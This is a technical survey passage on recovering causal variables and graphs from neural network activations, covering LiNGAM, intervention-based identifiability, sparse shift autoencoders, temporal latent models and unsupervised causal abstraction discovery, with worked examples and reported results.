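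One can recover arrows from ICA by making different assumptions about what the sources are. In the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model (LiNGAM), which Shohei Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006, the researcher already has the causal variables, and the hidden sources are the separate noise terms that affect each one. For example, suppose that

x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = 2x₁ + e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are independent and non-Gaussian. Rearranging gives e₁ = x₁ and e₂ = x₂ − 2x₁. ICA recovers these two formulas, but in an unknown order and scale. LiNGAM then has to match each formula to the variable whose noise it describes, and that variable must appear in the formula. The formula for e₁ contains only x₁, so it belongs to x₁, which leaves the other for x₂. Rescaling that formula so that x₂ has a coefficient of 1 gives x₂ − 2x₁, which shows an arrow from x₁ to x₂ with strength 2.

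This determines the arrow's direction, which independence tests alone could not do. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that both directions would fit equally well if the variables were Gaussian. With more variables, the same reasoning gives a unique graph if there are no loops and no unmeasured common causes.

However, LiNGAM fails on the adding network because the sum of the first two numbers has no noise of its own. That leaves three variables but only two independent sources, so the mixing table has no inverse. LiNGAM also needs linear effects and a list of causal variables, and ICA and SAEs were supposed to provide that list. To learn hidden variables and the arrows between them together, researchers need other evidence, such as interventions or pairs of inputs that differ in only a few concepts.

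## Recovering causally related variables from interventions and paired inputs

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that hidden variables don't affect one another, but the variables in an algorithm do, because each intermediate value depends on earlier ones. Causal representation learning studies when data determine both the hidden variables and the causal graph connecting them. It assumes that an unknown mixing function g turns latent variables c, which may cause one another, into measurements x = g(c), and it aims to undo g and recover the graph. In their 2026 position paper, Joshi and colleagues explain that these latents count as causal because people can imagine intervening on them. Independent samples can't identify even unrelated latents when the mixing is nonlinear, so researchers typically need data from several interventions.

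### How interventions separate mixed variables

Suppose a review's text reflects two latent variables, its topic t and its sentiment s, and topic affects sentiment because people write angrier reviews of airlines than of films. Let t be standard Gaussian and let s = t + e, where e is independent standard Gaussian noise. Researchers see only two linear mixtures of t and s, with unknown weights. As with the rotated Gaussians in the last section, they can't recover t and s from observational data alone.

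Now suppose the researchers get two more data sets. In one, an experimenter assigned topics at random, with a variance of 4. In the other, the experimenter assigned sentiments at random, with a variance of 1, regardless of the topic.

| Data set | −2 × log density, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | t² + (s − t)² |
| Topic assigned | t²/4 + (s − t)² |
| Sentiment assigned | t² + s² |

Researchers can estimate each expression in terms of the measurements without knowing t or s. Subtracting the second from the first leaves ¾t², because sentiment depends on topic in the same way in both data sets, so that term cancels. This difference is the square of a single combination of the measurements, which must be the topic, up to scale. Researchers can then identify sentiment as the only direction uncorrelated with topic in the third data set. Assigning topics changed the spread of sentiments,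 but assigning sentiments did not affect topics, so the causal arrow runs from topic to sentiment.

Without the third data set, researchers could replace s with s − t, which equals e. Since e is independent of t, the resulting graph has no arrow, yet it fits the other two data sets equally well.

Both experiments are perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from its causes, as hard interventions do, but can give it random values instead of a constant. In 2023, Chandler Squires and colleagues proved that one such intervention per latent is enough when the mixing and the causal effects are both linear, and that leaving out even one can make different models indistinguishable. That same year, Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues dropped both linearity assumptions but needed two interventions per latent. In 2022, Johann Brehmer and colleagues used pairs that show the same case before and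 after an intervention, while Sébastien Lachapelle and colleagues relied on each latent having few causes.

| Kind of guarantee | Data needed | Main assumptions | Recovered up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mixing | Ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each latent | Latents affect one another linearly | Order and scale, with the graph |
| Nonparametric mixing | Two different perfect interventions on each latent | Smooth, invertible mixing; interventions that change the distributions enough | Order and an invertible transformation of each latent, with the graph |
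| Paired data | The same case before and after an unknown perfect intervention | One latent targeted at a time, and every latent targeted in some pairs; all other noise unchanged | Order and an invertible transformation of each latent, with the graph |
| Sparse mechanisms | Time series, or records of actions that affect the latents | Few causes per latent, in sufficiently different patterns; no effects within a time step | Order and a transformation of each latent |

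Nobody has cleanly intervened on the topics and sentiments of internet text, so the versions built for language models use other sources of variation, namely pairs of texts, word order, and differences in the model's own behavior.

### Encoding the difference between two texts

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts, but not in all of them. One example pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". Of the five concepts in each phrase, only the adjective, the color and the texture change.

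They run a language model on both texts and subtract one set of final-layer activations from the other, using the last word of each text. If the activations are a linear function of the concepts, everything that the two texts share cancels out. A sparse shift autoencoder then encodes the difference δ as a list of concept changes, r(δ), and a linear decoder q rebuilds δ from the list. Training tries to

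minimize the average of ‖δ − q(r(δ))‖², with at most β nonzero entries in r(δ) on average.

In practice, the team limits the sum of the entries' absolute values instead, because gradient descent can't work directly with a count. The guarantee needs four conditions:

1. The activations are a linear function of the concepts.
2. The concepts that vary within pairs have linearly independent directions, so there can't be more of them than the layer has dimensions.
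3. The changes span every combination of these concepts.
4. For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed include, between them, changes in every other concept. When several concepts change at once, the sizes of their changes vary continuously.

If β also equals the true average number of changes, every optimal solution recovers the changes up to order and scale. Each decoder column is then a direction that alters a single concept. Without the limit on nonzero entries, any invertible mixture of the concepts would rebuild the differences equally well, so one learned direction might alter all of them. Under condition 4, such a mixture needs more nonzero entries on average than the true concepts.

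The fourth condition can be met even when most concepts change in every pair. With ten concepts, for example, nine could change each time, provided that each concept is the one that stays fixed in some pairs. The concepts may also be correlated.

However, concepts that switch on or off can violate its second half. Suppose that whenever either of two concepts changes, it changes by +1 or −1. When both change, either their sum or their difference is zero, so a wrong code that uses the sum and the difference has only one nonzero entry, while the true code has two. When only one concept changes, the true code has one nonzero entry and the wrong code has two. The wrong code is therefore sparser if both concepts change in more than half of the pairs.

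The second condition is also hard to meet if researchers pair texts at random, which Joshi and colleagues suggest as an easy way to get data. Two random sentences can differ in almost any way, and a layer with a few thousand dimensions may have to represent many more concepts than that. The true average number of changes in real text is also unknown. The team chooses the settings that give the most consistent results across random seeds.

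### Sentiment and topic that always change together

In their 2026 position paper, Joshi and colleagues warn that the method can't recover sentiment and topic separately if they always change together. For example, suppose sentiment moves the activations along (1, 0), topic moves them along (0, 1), and every pair consists of an angry airline review and a happy film review. Then the difference in activations within each pair is always (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

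The autoencoder can represent each of these differences with one nonzero entry by using a single direction, (1, 1). It recovers this joint direction, and adding it to the activations changes both concepts. More pairs of the same kind don't help, because none of them shows a change in sentiment alone.

If the two concepts always change together but by independently varying amounts, the differences fill a plane. Researchers can identify the plane but not the two concepts' directions within it, because every difference has two nonzero entries under almost any pair of directions.

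Suppose researchers now add pairs of film reviews that differ only in sentiment. These pairs fix the sentiment direction, but the learned topic direction can still contain any amount of sentiment. For example, the direction (0.5, 1) would explain the data as sparsely as (0, 1). To separate the two concepts completely, researchers also need pairs that differ in topic but not sentiment, such as an angry airline review and an equally angry film review.

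### What the sparse shift experiments tested

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. They measured recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the average correlation between each learned dimension and the concept matched to it. A score of 1 is perfect. The table compares some of the Gemma results with those of a public sparse autoencoder (SAE) for the same model and a probe trained on concept labels.

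| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Public SAE | Labeled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French words | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts, one changing per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (true and false answers) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The advantage was clearest on the correlated concepts, where the theory predicts that pairs help. The refusal scores differ by less than the spread between runs, and the labeled probe did much better on both sycophancy and refusal. The constructed data sets, including those in the first two rows, had only about 100 to 200 examples each. The team also gave the autoencoder as many dimensions as the model's activations have, although the theorem assumes one dimension per varying concept. When they varied this number, extra dimensions lowered the MCC substantially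 but improved steering accuracy.

Most of the steering tests measured the angle between a learned direction and the actual difference in activations for pairs that differ in one concept, without steering the network. In one test, an English-to-French direction learned from words for occupations transferred well to household objects, while directions from ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines.

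Joshi and colleagues intervened on the model in one experiment, which used gender. They chose the decoder column that correlated best with gender labels and added it to the last layer of Gemma-2B while the model continued prompts such as "The CEO of the tech startup announced". This column made the model switch to female pronouns at a lower steering strength than the public SAE's direction did. Because no later layer computes anything from the edited activations, the experiment shows that the direction affects word choice but not that the network uses it as a variable in its reasoning.

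The method also returns no arrows. Its concepts may depend on one another, but the autoencoder doesn't learn how.

### Learning relations between words

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, do learn arrows. They assume that the activations xₜ at word t are a linear mixture of latents zₜ, which follow

zₜ = B₁zₜ₋₁ + B₂zₜ₋₂ + … + Mzₜ + εₜ.

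Each table B gives the effects of latents at an earlier word, M gives the effects among latents at the same word, and εₜ is independent noise. The training loss has three parts:

reconstruction error + α × (sum of the absolute noise values) + β × (sum of the absolute entries in M and every B).

The second part assumes the noise has a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak than a Gaussian. The team avoids Gaussian noise because rotating it leaves its distribution unchanged. The third part favors few arrows.

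The theorem, which adapts an earlier result for nonlinear systems, gives conditions for recovering the latents up to order and scale. It requires smooth probability densities, enough variation in how the past affects the present, and a sparse graph in which no variable has a neighbor connected to all of that variable's other neighbors. Recovering the causal graph also requires that any two connected latents at the same word have different causes at earlier words.

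The Laplace distribution doesn't meet the first requirement, because its density has a corner at the peak. It also fails the second, which concerns second and third derivatives of the log density, because these are zero everywhere except at such corners. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the noise that Song and colleagues assume in training and use in their simulations. Their method still worked well in those simulations, with an MCC of about 0.9 for up to 1,024 latents and 50 million samples. Of two earlier nonlinear methods, one ran out of memory above 200 dimensions and the other couldn't handle more than 16 dimensions.

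They then trained the model on Pythia-160M, using 50 million tokens of text and relations that reach back up to 20 tokens. In their main examples, they looked for 3,072 latents in a layer with 768 dimensions. A linear mixture with more latents than dimensions has no inverse in general, but they argue that sparse latents make it effectively invertible.

The strongest relations are easy to understand. Adjectives of nationality lead to nouns that often follow them (coefficient 0.81), and official words such as "senate" lead to verbs such as "deny" and "order" (0.99). In legal text, a feature for "appeals" leads to one for "affirmed". To measure how far such a relation stands out, the team divided its coefficient by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. On legal text this gave 19.95, compared with 0.54 for a regression on ordinary SAE features. The penalty on arrows probably explains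 part of the gap, because it pushes most coefficients toward zero, which also shrinks the standard deviation.

Song and colleagues checked the latents by comparing activations for word pairs such as "king" and "queen", but reported no interventions on Pythia itself. Their arrows, like those in Causal Concept Graphs, join features within a single layer, so neither feature can cause the other when the model processes a finished document. The arrow from "appeals" to "affirmed" is therefore not a step in Pythia's computation, though it may correctly describe how judges write.

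### Starting from differences in behavior

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) starts from a language model's behavior. Suppose a model reads short biographies and predicts whether each person earns a six-figure salary. It usually predicts yes for lawyers and no for painters. For accountants and others with middling incomes, it predicts yes more often for men. Its answers fall into four classes, which can be explained by two concepts, occupation and gender.

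A concept differentiates two classes if changing it is necessary to move any example from the first class to the second, and sufficient for at least some examples. For example, gender differentiates the two middle classes. The main assumption is that every concept in the high-level model differentiates some pair of classes by itself.

The method passes the final layer's activations through a small bottleneck with one dimension per concept. Training has two goals. The bottleneck must predict the behavior class through a simple function, in which the log-probability of each class is linear in the concepts, apart from a normalizing term. For each pair of classes k and l, it must also contain examples for which

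(concepts in class l) ≈ (concepts in class k) + δₖₗ,

where δₖₗ is a learned shift with one nonzero entry. Together, the shifts must cover every dimension.

Goyal and colleagues prove that meeting the first goal recovers the concepts up to an invertible linear mixture and a constant offset. If the assumptions hold, meeting the second goal as well recovers them up to order and scale. The sparsity argument resembles the one for paired texts, but here the procedure has to find suitable pairs itself.

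In simulations with two or three latents, the MCC ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. The team then used real biographies, with the activations of three language models:

| Model | With one-concept shifts | Prediction and reconstruction only |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.54 |

These scores are also MCCs. Features from an SAE reached 0.51 on Llama. On a related measure of disentanglement, the new method scored 0.86, while the best pair of SAE features scored 0.76 even when the team used the true concept labels to choose them. But the SAEs weren't trained to predict these classes, and the researchers had simulated the salary answers from gender and occupation. The results show that the method can extract two concepts that matter for the simulated answers, but not that Llama uses gender this way when generating its own answers.

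The case study on refusal did use Llama's own behavior. Goyal and colleagues grouped harmful prompts, harmless prompts, and harmless prompts that look harmful into three classes by how likely Llama was to refuse them. The method arranged them along two axes, which the team interpreted as harmfulness and topic. The arrangement is weak evidence for that interpretation, because there was no correct answer to compare it with and the training objective itself favors shifts along single axes.

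The definition of a differentiating concept uses interchange interventions in the proposed high-level model. The team didn't test the recovered concepts by editing Llama's activations and left steering to future work.

### Variables behind the text and variables in the computation

Each of the three methods rests on a theorem about the latent variables that produce the data. When researchers apply such theorems to text, the latents are usually properties of the situation the text describes or of its author. The network's algorithm, however, consists of variables that the network computes and then uses. These variables can coincide with the latents, but none of the theorems guarantees that they do.

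They coincide when a network has to infer what produced a text to predict it well, and then uses that inference, stored in its activations, to make the prediction. *Latent Causal Probing* (2024) cites a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, which developed a representation of the board. The state of the board determines which moves are legal, so it helps generate the data and is useful for predicting the next move. When researchers changed the stored board, the predicted moves changed accordingly, which is evidence that the network uses this representation.

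The activations can also encode a latent that no later layer uses. For example, a writer's nationality might affect spelling, and a method might recover nationality perfectly even though the network doesn't use it on the task an auditor cares about.

Conversely, a network can compute a variable that no one would include among the causes of its input. In the adding network, the three input numbers generate the data, while S = x + y exists only because the network calculates it. Suppose that one layer stores

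h = (x, y, z, S),

and that researchers collect pairs in which one number changes at a time. Increasing x by 1 changes the activations by (1, 0, 0, 1), because S rises too. A sparse shift autoencoder with three dimensions would return this as the direction for x, with similar directions for y and z. It wouldn't return (0, 0, 0, 1), the direction for S alone, because no pair of inputs differs in that way. Adding a fourth latent for S breaks the third condition of the theorem, since the changes in S are always the sum of the changes in x and y.

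To test whether later layers use S, researchers have to change S while leaving x and y as they are, and the pairs contain no example of this edit. The recorded inputs and outputs are consistent with any effect the edit could have, as Guo and colleagues proved for passive data.

In a later layer that stores only S and z, a sparse shift autoencoder with two dimensions would recover both, as ICA does.

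### What it means to intervene on a latent in a frozen network

In the original theorems, an intervention on a latent changes the process that generates the data. For a language model with fixed weights, this means giving it different text. Translating an English sentence into French, for example, makes the network recompute its activations at every word and layer. By contrast, editing an activation changes only that activation and whatever depends on it.

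Joshi and colleagues connect interventions to paired inputs by assuming that adding the French direction to an English sentence's final-layer activations produces the activations that the French sentence would have had. This is plausible at the last word in the last layer. If the direction were added at that word in an earlier layer, the activations at the other words would still reflect English, so later layers would receive a combination that neither sentence produces.

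Researchers could try using activation edits as the interventions that the theorems need. But the theorems assume that each intervention targets a single latent variable, and researchers can edit a single variable only if they already know which activations encode it.

Even a correctly identified direction may not give much control. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) separates the approximate effect of a small edit into three factors: causal capacity, concept responsiveness and concept alignment. It studies 50 concepts by adding directions at five depths, from about 20% to 95% of the way through the model. An identifiability theorem can justify the choice of direction, but researchers still need to measure the edit's effect.

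### Concepts that need several coordinates

Sometimes researchers can identify a group of coordinates, such as the plane containing sentiment and topic, but can't separate the coordinates inside it. In 2025, Xiusi Li and colleagues used paired observations to determine which latents can't be distinguished and must count as one higher-level variable. A single concept may also need several coordinates, as when SAEs spread sentiment over about 10 features. *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, by Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, defines concepts more loosely than causal latents and proves that sufficiently diverse data can identify them. Their method recovers each concept's subspace, but only up to a linear change of coordinates.

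Such a group of coordinates is called a block. Blocks are identifiable if every solution finds the same ones, up to their order and an invertible change of coordinates within each. Two researchers could then agree on which block represents sentiment but disagree about every coordinate in it. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, ask whether a high-level model built on one researcher's blocks would still work with the other's.

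They use the constructive version of causal abstraction, with one block for each high-level variable and interventions that set whole blocks. Their theorem describes exactly which changes of coordinates preserve every abstraction built on those blocks. A change T does so if and only if

T = σ ∘ D,

where D applies a separate invertible change within each block and σ then moves coordinates to new positions. Researchers must also keep track of where each block's coordinates went. Any other change of coordinates breaks at least one abstraction. The proof uses the high-level model that keeps each block's full value. If the new coordinates still let us compute each of these values from its own group, T can't have mixed the blocks.

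The simplest failure needs only two bits, X₁ and X₂, each of which is its own block and its own high-level variable. Let the new coordinates be Y₁ = X₁ XOR X₂ and Y₂ = X₂. No information is lost, because X₁ = Y₁ XOR Y₂. But consider what happens when researchers set X₁ to 0:

| Original bits (X₁, X₂) | New coordinates (Y₁, Y₂) | New coordinates after setting X₁ to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
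| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

The edit sets one variable to a constant in the original coordinates, but in the new ones it copies Y₂ into Y₁, so the value it writes depends on the current state. The first high-level variable now depends on both coordinates and the second depends on one of them, so the two variables no longer have separate blocks of coordinates.

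A change of coordinates that mixes blocks can still preserve an abstraction if the abstraction discards the mixed information. Suppose the first block contains X₁ and X₂, the second contains X₃ and X₄, and each high-level variable is the XOR of its block. If the new coordinates replace X₁ with X₁ XOR X₃ and X₂ with X₂ XOR X₃, then X₃ appears twice in the first high-level variable and cancels out, so both high-level variables keep their values.

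When several block values stand for the same high-level value, researchers also need a rule for choosing one. For example, setting sentiment to "positive" requires choosing among many positive activation patterns. In their experiment, Zaghw and colleagues use the pattern closest to the current one.

That experiment is small and uses only synthetic data. A nonlinear function turns two pairs of random numbers into 10 measurements. Each autoencoder has two blocks of two coordinates, and the high-level model keeps only one number from each pair. The team trained a reference autoencoder and ten others, and accepted those with a reconstruction error of at most 0.01, on a scale where always predicting the average would score 1. The reference and four of the ten passed. The other six had errors of about 0.10, even though their architecture matched the process that generated the data.

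They then chose new values for the high-level variables, edited the corresponding block in the reference autoencoder, and used fitted maps to transfer each edit to the other four. They compared the decoded results with the measurements the true process would have produced. Across 5,000 edits for each variable, the error was about 0.007 in the reference and between 0.009 and 0.012 in the others, not far above their reconstruction errors. The edits had nearly the same effect in all five models, even though the models used different internal coordinates.

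The researchers chose the high-level model in advance and used labeled examples to find which block carried which concept. The theorem also takes the blocks and the abstraction as given, and it doesn't assume that the factors that generated the data are the same as the high-level concepts. Zaghw and colleagues list recovering the blocks and the abstraction under explicit assumptions as one of the main open problems.

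## Learning the high-level model directly from activations

Each method so far supplies only part of a high-level model, such as its arrows or a list of candidate variables. In June 2026, Saulus and colleagues published unsupervised causal abstraction discovery, a method that tries to learn the variables, arrows, functions and alignment map together, without anyone proposing an algorithm first. It assumes that neurons influence one another only through a small number of shared quantities, which become the variables of the high-level model.

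### Neurons that act through shared factors

Saulus and colleagues call the shared quantities latent factors. A factor graph contains neurons and factors, and each arrow connects a neuron and a factor, in either direction. A factor's parents are the neurons with arrows into it, and its children are the neurons it has arrows to. One neuron can directly influence another only if the first is a parent and the second a child of the same factor. Romain Lopez and colleagues introduced these graphs in 2022 to make causal discovery easier when there are many variables, such as genes. They wanted to learn the graph over the variables, whereas Saulus and colleagues want to learn the factors.

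Suppose we treat x, y, z, S and T in the adding network as five neurons. The first factor has parents x and y, child S, and value x + y. The second has parents S and z, child T, and value S + z. Since S is a child of the first factor and a parent of the second, the high-level model has an arrow from the first to the second. This is the correct algorithm, so a procedure that found these two factors would have discovered how the network adds.

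A slightly larger case shows how one could find factors that nobody can observe. Take six neurons, with 1, 2 and 3 in one layer and 4, 5 and 6 in the next:

- Factor 1 has parents 1 and 2, and children 4 and 5.
- Factor 2 has parents 2 and 3, and children 5 and 6.

Suppose researchers have worked out which neurons influence which:

| | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
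| Neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This table, A, is the adjacency matrix. The aim is to write it in terms of two other tables, Q, which lists each factor's parents, and R, which lists its children:

Aᵢⱼ = 1 if Qᵢₖ = 1 and Rⱼₖ = 1 for at least one factor k, and Aᵢⱼ = 0 otherwise.

This is a Boolean factorization, which differs from ordinary matrix multiplication in that overlaps count only once. For instance, neuron 2 influences neuron 5 through both factors, but the entry is still 1. The smallest number of factors that can reproduce a table is its Boolean rank, and the method assumes this is much smaller than the number of neurons.

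We find the factors from the rows that don't contain any smaller nonzero row. Neuron 1's row lists neurons 4 and 5, and neuron 3's row lists 5 and 6. Neuron 2's row contains both, so we set it aside. The two remaining rows list the children of the two factors. In the same way, the columns for neurons 4 and 6 give the parents, {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Neuron 1 influences neuron 4 but not neuron 6, so neuron 1's row and neuron 4's column must describe the same factor.

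This works because neurons 1, 3, 4 and 6 are anchors, each linked to a single factor. Neurons 1 and 3 are in-anchors, which feed only one factor, and neurons 4 and 6 are out-anchors, which receive input from only one factor. If we delete neurons 1 and 3, only neuron 2 is left in the first layer, and it influences neurons 4, 5 and 6. A single factor is then enough to explain the table, so we can no longer tell that there were two.

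### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem states that if neurons interact through a factor graph without loops, and no noise enters the factors directly, the model over the factors is a causal abstraction of the network. This holds for every distribution of inputs and every edit that clamps neurons to fixed values. The theorem is true almost by construction, because the state map computes each factor with the same function as the factor graph.

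The way the theorem translates edits is less obvious. Suppose that neurons 4 and 6 feed a third factor. Writing Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ for the factors' values, the high-level model computes

Z₃ = F(f₄(Z₁), f₆(Z₂)),

where f₄ and f₆ are the functions that compute neurons 4 and 6. If researchers clamp neuron 4 to a value c, this becomes

Z₃ = F(c, f₆(Z₂)).

Z₁ keeps its value but no longer affects Z₃. The clamp therefore changes a function in the high-level model, whereas an interchange intervention gives a high-level variable a new value.

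The theorem doesn't guarantee that researchers can set one factor without changing the others. Clamping both parents of factor 1 also disturbs factor 2, because neuron 2 feeds both factors. Researchers could change only neuron 1, but to reach a chosen value of factor 1 they would first have to know the current value of neuron 2. This difficulty is fairly general. *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu, 2024) proves that when both models and the map between them are linear, a high-level model that supports every hard intervention can't have two variables computed from the same neuron. Saulus and colleagues can allow shared neurons because they require less of the high-level interventions.

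The second result is that, with unlimited data, researchers can recover the graph of which neurons influence which, including the directions, if every factor has at least two parents and the PC algorithm's three assumptions hold (the Markov condition, faithfulness and causal sufficiency). If every factor also has at least one in-anchor and one out-anchor, only one anchored factorization fits, apart from the order of the factors. Researchers don't need to know in advance which neurons are the anchors.

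Not every graph has an anchored factorization. For example, no set of factors with anchors can produce a graph in which three neurons each influence two of the three neurons in the next layer and each skips a different one. Saulus and colleagues show that the factors can sometimes be recovered under a weaker condition, in which each factor has an in-anchor but its children only have to differ enough from those of the other factors. They have not proved a full uniqueness theorem for this condition.

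They argue that anchors are plausible in a large network, where most neurons may contribute to many concepts but a few probably contribute to only one. Constructive abstraction requires much more, because it sorts neurons into separate groups, which makes every neuron in a group an anchor. But the assumption depends on the choice of coordinates. In the small "p and q" network from earlier, a 20-degree rotation mixes both inputs into both hidden neurons, so neither is an out-anchor for p or q.

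The last theorem covers the factors' values. In general, researchers can recover each factor only up to an invertible transformation, because the network behaves the same if later neurons undo a change to these values, such as by halving a sum that was doubled. Researchers can recover each factor up to scale and a constant offset if every factor is a linear function of its parents, or if every neuron is a linear function of its factors. Both results also assume out-anchors and neurons that can take any real value.

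### Training the factor model

In practice, the method learns the graph and the functions together. Each round of training has four steps:

1. For every pair of a neuron and a factor, choose whether the neuron is a parent, a child or neither. The program draws these choices at random from probabilities that it learns.
2. Compute each factor from its parents, using a linear function or a small neural network.
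3. Predict each neuron from the factors that feed it, allowing for some Gaussian noise.
4. Adjust the probabilities and functions to make the recorded activations more likely.

Formally, training tries to

maximize the average of Σⱼ log p(xⱼ | the factors that feed neuron j),

where xⱼ is the activation of neuron j, and the sum leaves out any neuron that researchers clamped. The data can include both ordinary runs and runs with clamped neurons.

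Training also has to satisfy three constraints. The graph can't contain loops, so in a layered network all of a factor's parents must come from earlier layers than any of its children. Every factor must have an in-anchor and an out-anchor. The number of links must stay below a limit, which Saulus and colleagues set at 20% of all possible links between neurons and factors.

The adding network shows why clamped runs can help. On ordinary inputs, S + z and x + y + z predict T equally well. But if researchers clamp S to 20, T becomes 20 + z whatever x and y are, and only a graph in which T is computed from S predicts this.

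Saulus and colleagues also connect the training score to causal abstraction. When the learned functions can't change arbitrarily fast, the average gap between the two sides of the abstraction condition, τ(run(L, i)) and run(H, ω(i)), is at most

K × (−S − C),

where S is the training score and K and C are constants for a given set of learned functions and noise levels. Better predictions therefore guarantee a closer match, although K may be large if factors depend on one another in long chains. A small gap on its own wouldn't mean much, because factors that never vary would agree perfectly on both sides. They would also predict the neurons badly, so the training score guards against this version of the trivial model.

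### Recovering factors in simulated systems

Saulus and colleagues first tested the method on simulated systems with 16 to 128 neurons and three to eight factors. They generated five random graphs per setting, all with anchors. For each graph, they trained at least 60 models and kept the one that best predicted held-out data while satisfying the constraints. They measured the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) between the learned factors and the true ones.

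| Functions from neurons to factors | Functions from factors to neurons | Settings | Average MCC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 5 | 0.86 | 0.80–0.93 |
| Linear | Nonlinear | 2 | 0.82 | 0.76–0.87 |
| Nonlinear | Linear | 6 | 0.81 | 0.73–0.93 |
| Nonlinear | Nonlinear | 2 | 0.63 | 0.62–0.64 |

The average over the first 13 settings is 0.83. In the last two, the theory doesn't guarantee recovery up to scale, so ordinary correlation is expected to drop. The randomized dependence coefficient (RDC), which also detects nonlinear relationships, was 0.70 and 0.79 in those two settings.

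As a baseline, the team randomly rotated the factors learned with the settings in the third row, which mixes them together. The scores fell to between 0.58 and 0.65. An MCC of 0.83 is therefore clearly better than a random mixture but still leaves a good deal of error.

Some of that error arises because the learned factors mix the true ones together. In the two linear settings with 16 neurons and three factors, a linear regression on the learned factors predicted the true factors perfectly (R² = 1.00), but the MCC was only 0.88 in one setting and 0.87 in the other. The method had found all the right information but hadn't fully separated it into the right variables, even though the graphs had anchors and a unique separation exists in theory. Saulus and colleagues report large differences between graphs and suggest that better optimization may help.

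The results also give some evidence about how much the assumptions matter in practice. The method did about as well without noise as with it, even though, according to *Factored space models* (2024), deterministic systems usually have no causal graph that satisfies both faithfulness and the Markov condition. In two pairs of settings that differed only in noise, it scored 0.73 without noise and 0.82 with it, and 0.82 without noise and 0.78 with it. The factor model may be restrictive enough to make up for some of the missing noise, although no theorem shows this.

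In one linear setting with 64 neurons, including interventions in the training data made little difference. The MCC was 0.81 with interventions and 0.83 with ordinary data alone. Another version, trained on 46 kinds of intervention, scored 0.85 on 12 new kinds. It is unclear whether these results would hold for a trained network, where the factor model is at best an approximation.

### A network that tests divisibility by six

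Saulus and colleagues then applied the method to five small networks that decide whether a whole number below one million is divisible by 6. The networks receive the six digits and have three hidden layers of 32 neurons each. All five are almost perfectly accurate. A person might check whether the last digit is even and whether the digits add up to a multiple of 3, so the team expected to find factors for these properties.

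For each network, the team recorded 200,000 ordinary runs and 48,000 interventions, in which they clamped one neuron to a value it takes in normal operation. They clamped each of the 96 neurons on 500 inputs. They searched for models with two or three factors and reported results for the three-factor models.

The controls were divisibility by 5, 7 and 11, none of which helps with the task. The average nonlinear score was 0.72 for the expected concepts and 0.07 for the controls. The scores for individual concepts are less impressive. Each is the best match among the learned factors, averaged over the five networks.

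| Concept | Linear correlation | Nonlinear score (RDC) |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (control) | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Divisible by 7 (control) | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Divisible by 11 (control) | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The four expected concepts have an average nonlinear score of only 0.48 in this table, so the figure of 0.72 is too favorable. The method clearly found divisibility by 2 but only weakly found divisibility by 3. The sum of the digits scored no higher than divisibility by 5, so there is little evidence that the networks add up the digits as a person would.

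The controls are also quite easy to pass. Even a factor that only copied the network's final answer would pass them, because every multiple of 6 is also a multiple of 2 and of 3. Its correlation would be 0.45 with divisibility by 2 and 0.63 with divisibility by 3, but almost zero with divisibility by 5, 7 or 11. The observed correlation of 0.80 for divisibility by 2 is well above 0.45, which suggests that the method found a real intermediate quantity in this case. Running the method on untrained copies of the networks would have been a useful further check.

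The weak result for divisibility by 3 is hard to interpret. The method may have missed a variable that the networks use, or three factors may have been too few to include it. Saulus and colleagues suggest that the networks may instead use a shortcut that works only for numbers below a million. They point out that such methods are therefore difficult to validate, because researchers pick tasks where they expect a particular algorithm, and a good method might correctly find a different one.

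### What the learned arrows describe

In these networks, every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. This wiring fits a factor graph with only two factors. The first has all of layer 1 as parents and all of layer 2 as children, and the second connects layers 2 and 3 in the same way. Every neuron is then an anchor, so the uniqueness theorem applies. But the high-level model it identifies shows only that each layer depends on the one before, which the researchers already know from the wiring. For this model to be exact, a factor might also need to carry 32 separate numbers, as many as the layer it is supposed to summarize.

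The limit on links prevents the method from returning this graph. The two factors would use 128 of 192 possible links, or 67%, but the limit is 20%. With three factors, the limit allows at most 57 links, so at least 39 of the 96 neurons would have no link to any factor.

The learned arrows must therefore describe effective influence, meaning effects strong enough for a few numbers to capture. This is probably what an interpretability researcher wants, but the theorem is about the true graph. It doesn't define which effects are strong enough or establish whether the simplified graph is unique. Both could depend on the limit on links, the range of inputs and the size of the clamps. To extend the guarantee to trained networks, someone would need to define effective influence precisely and prove that the method recovers it.

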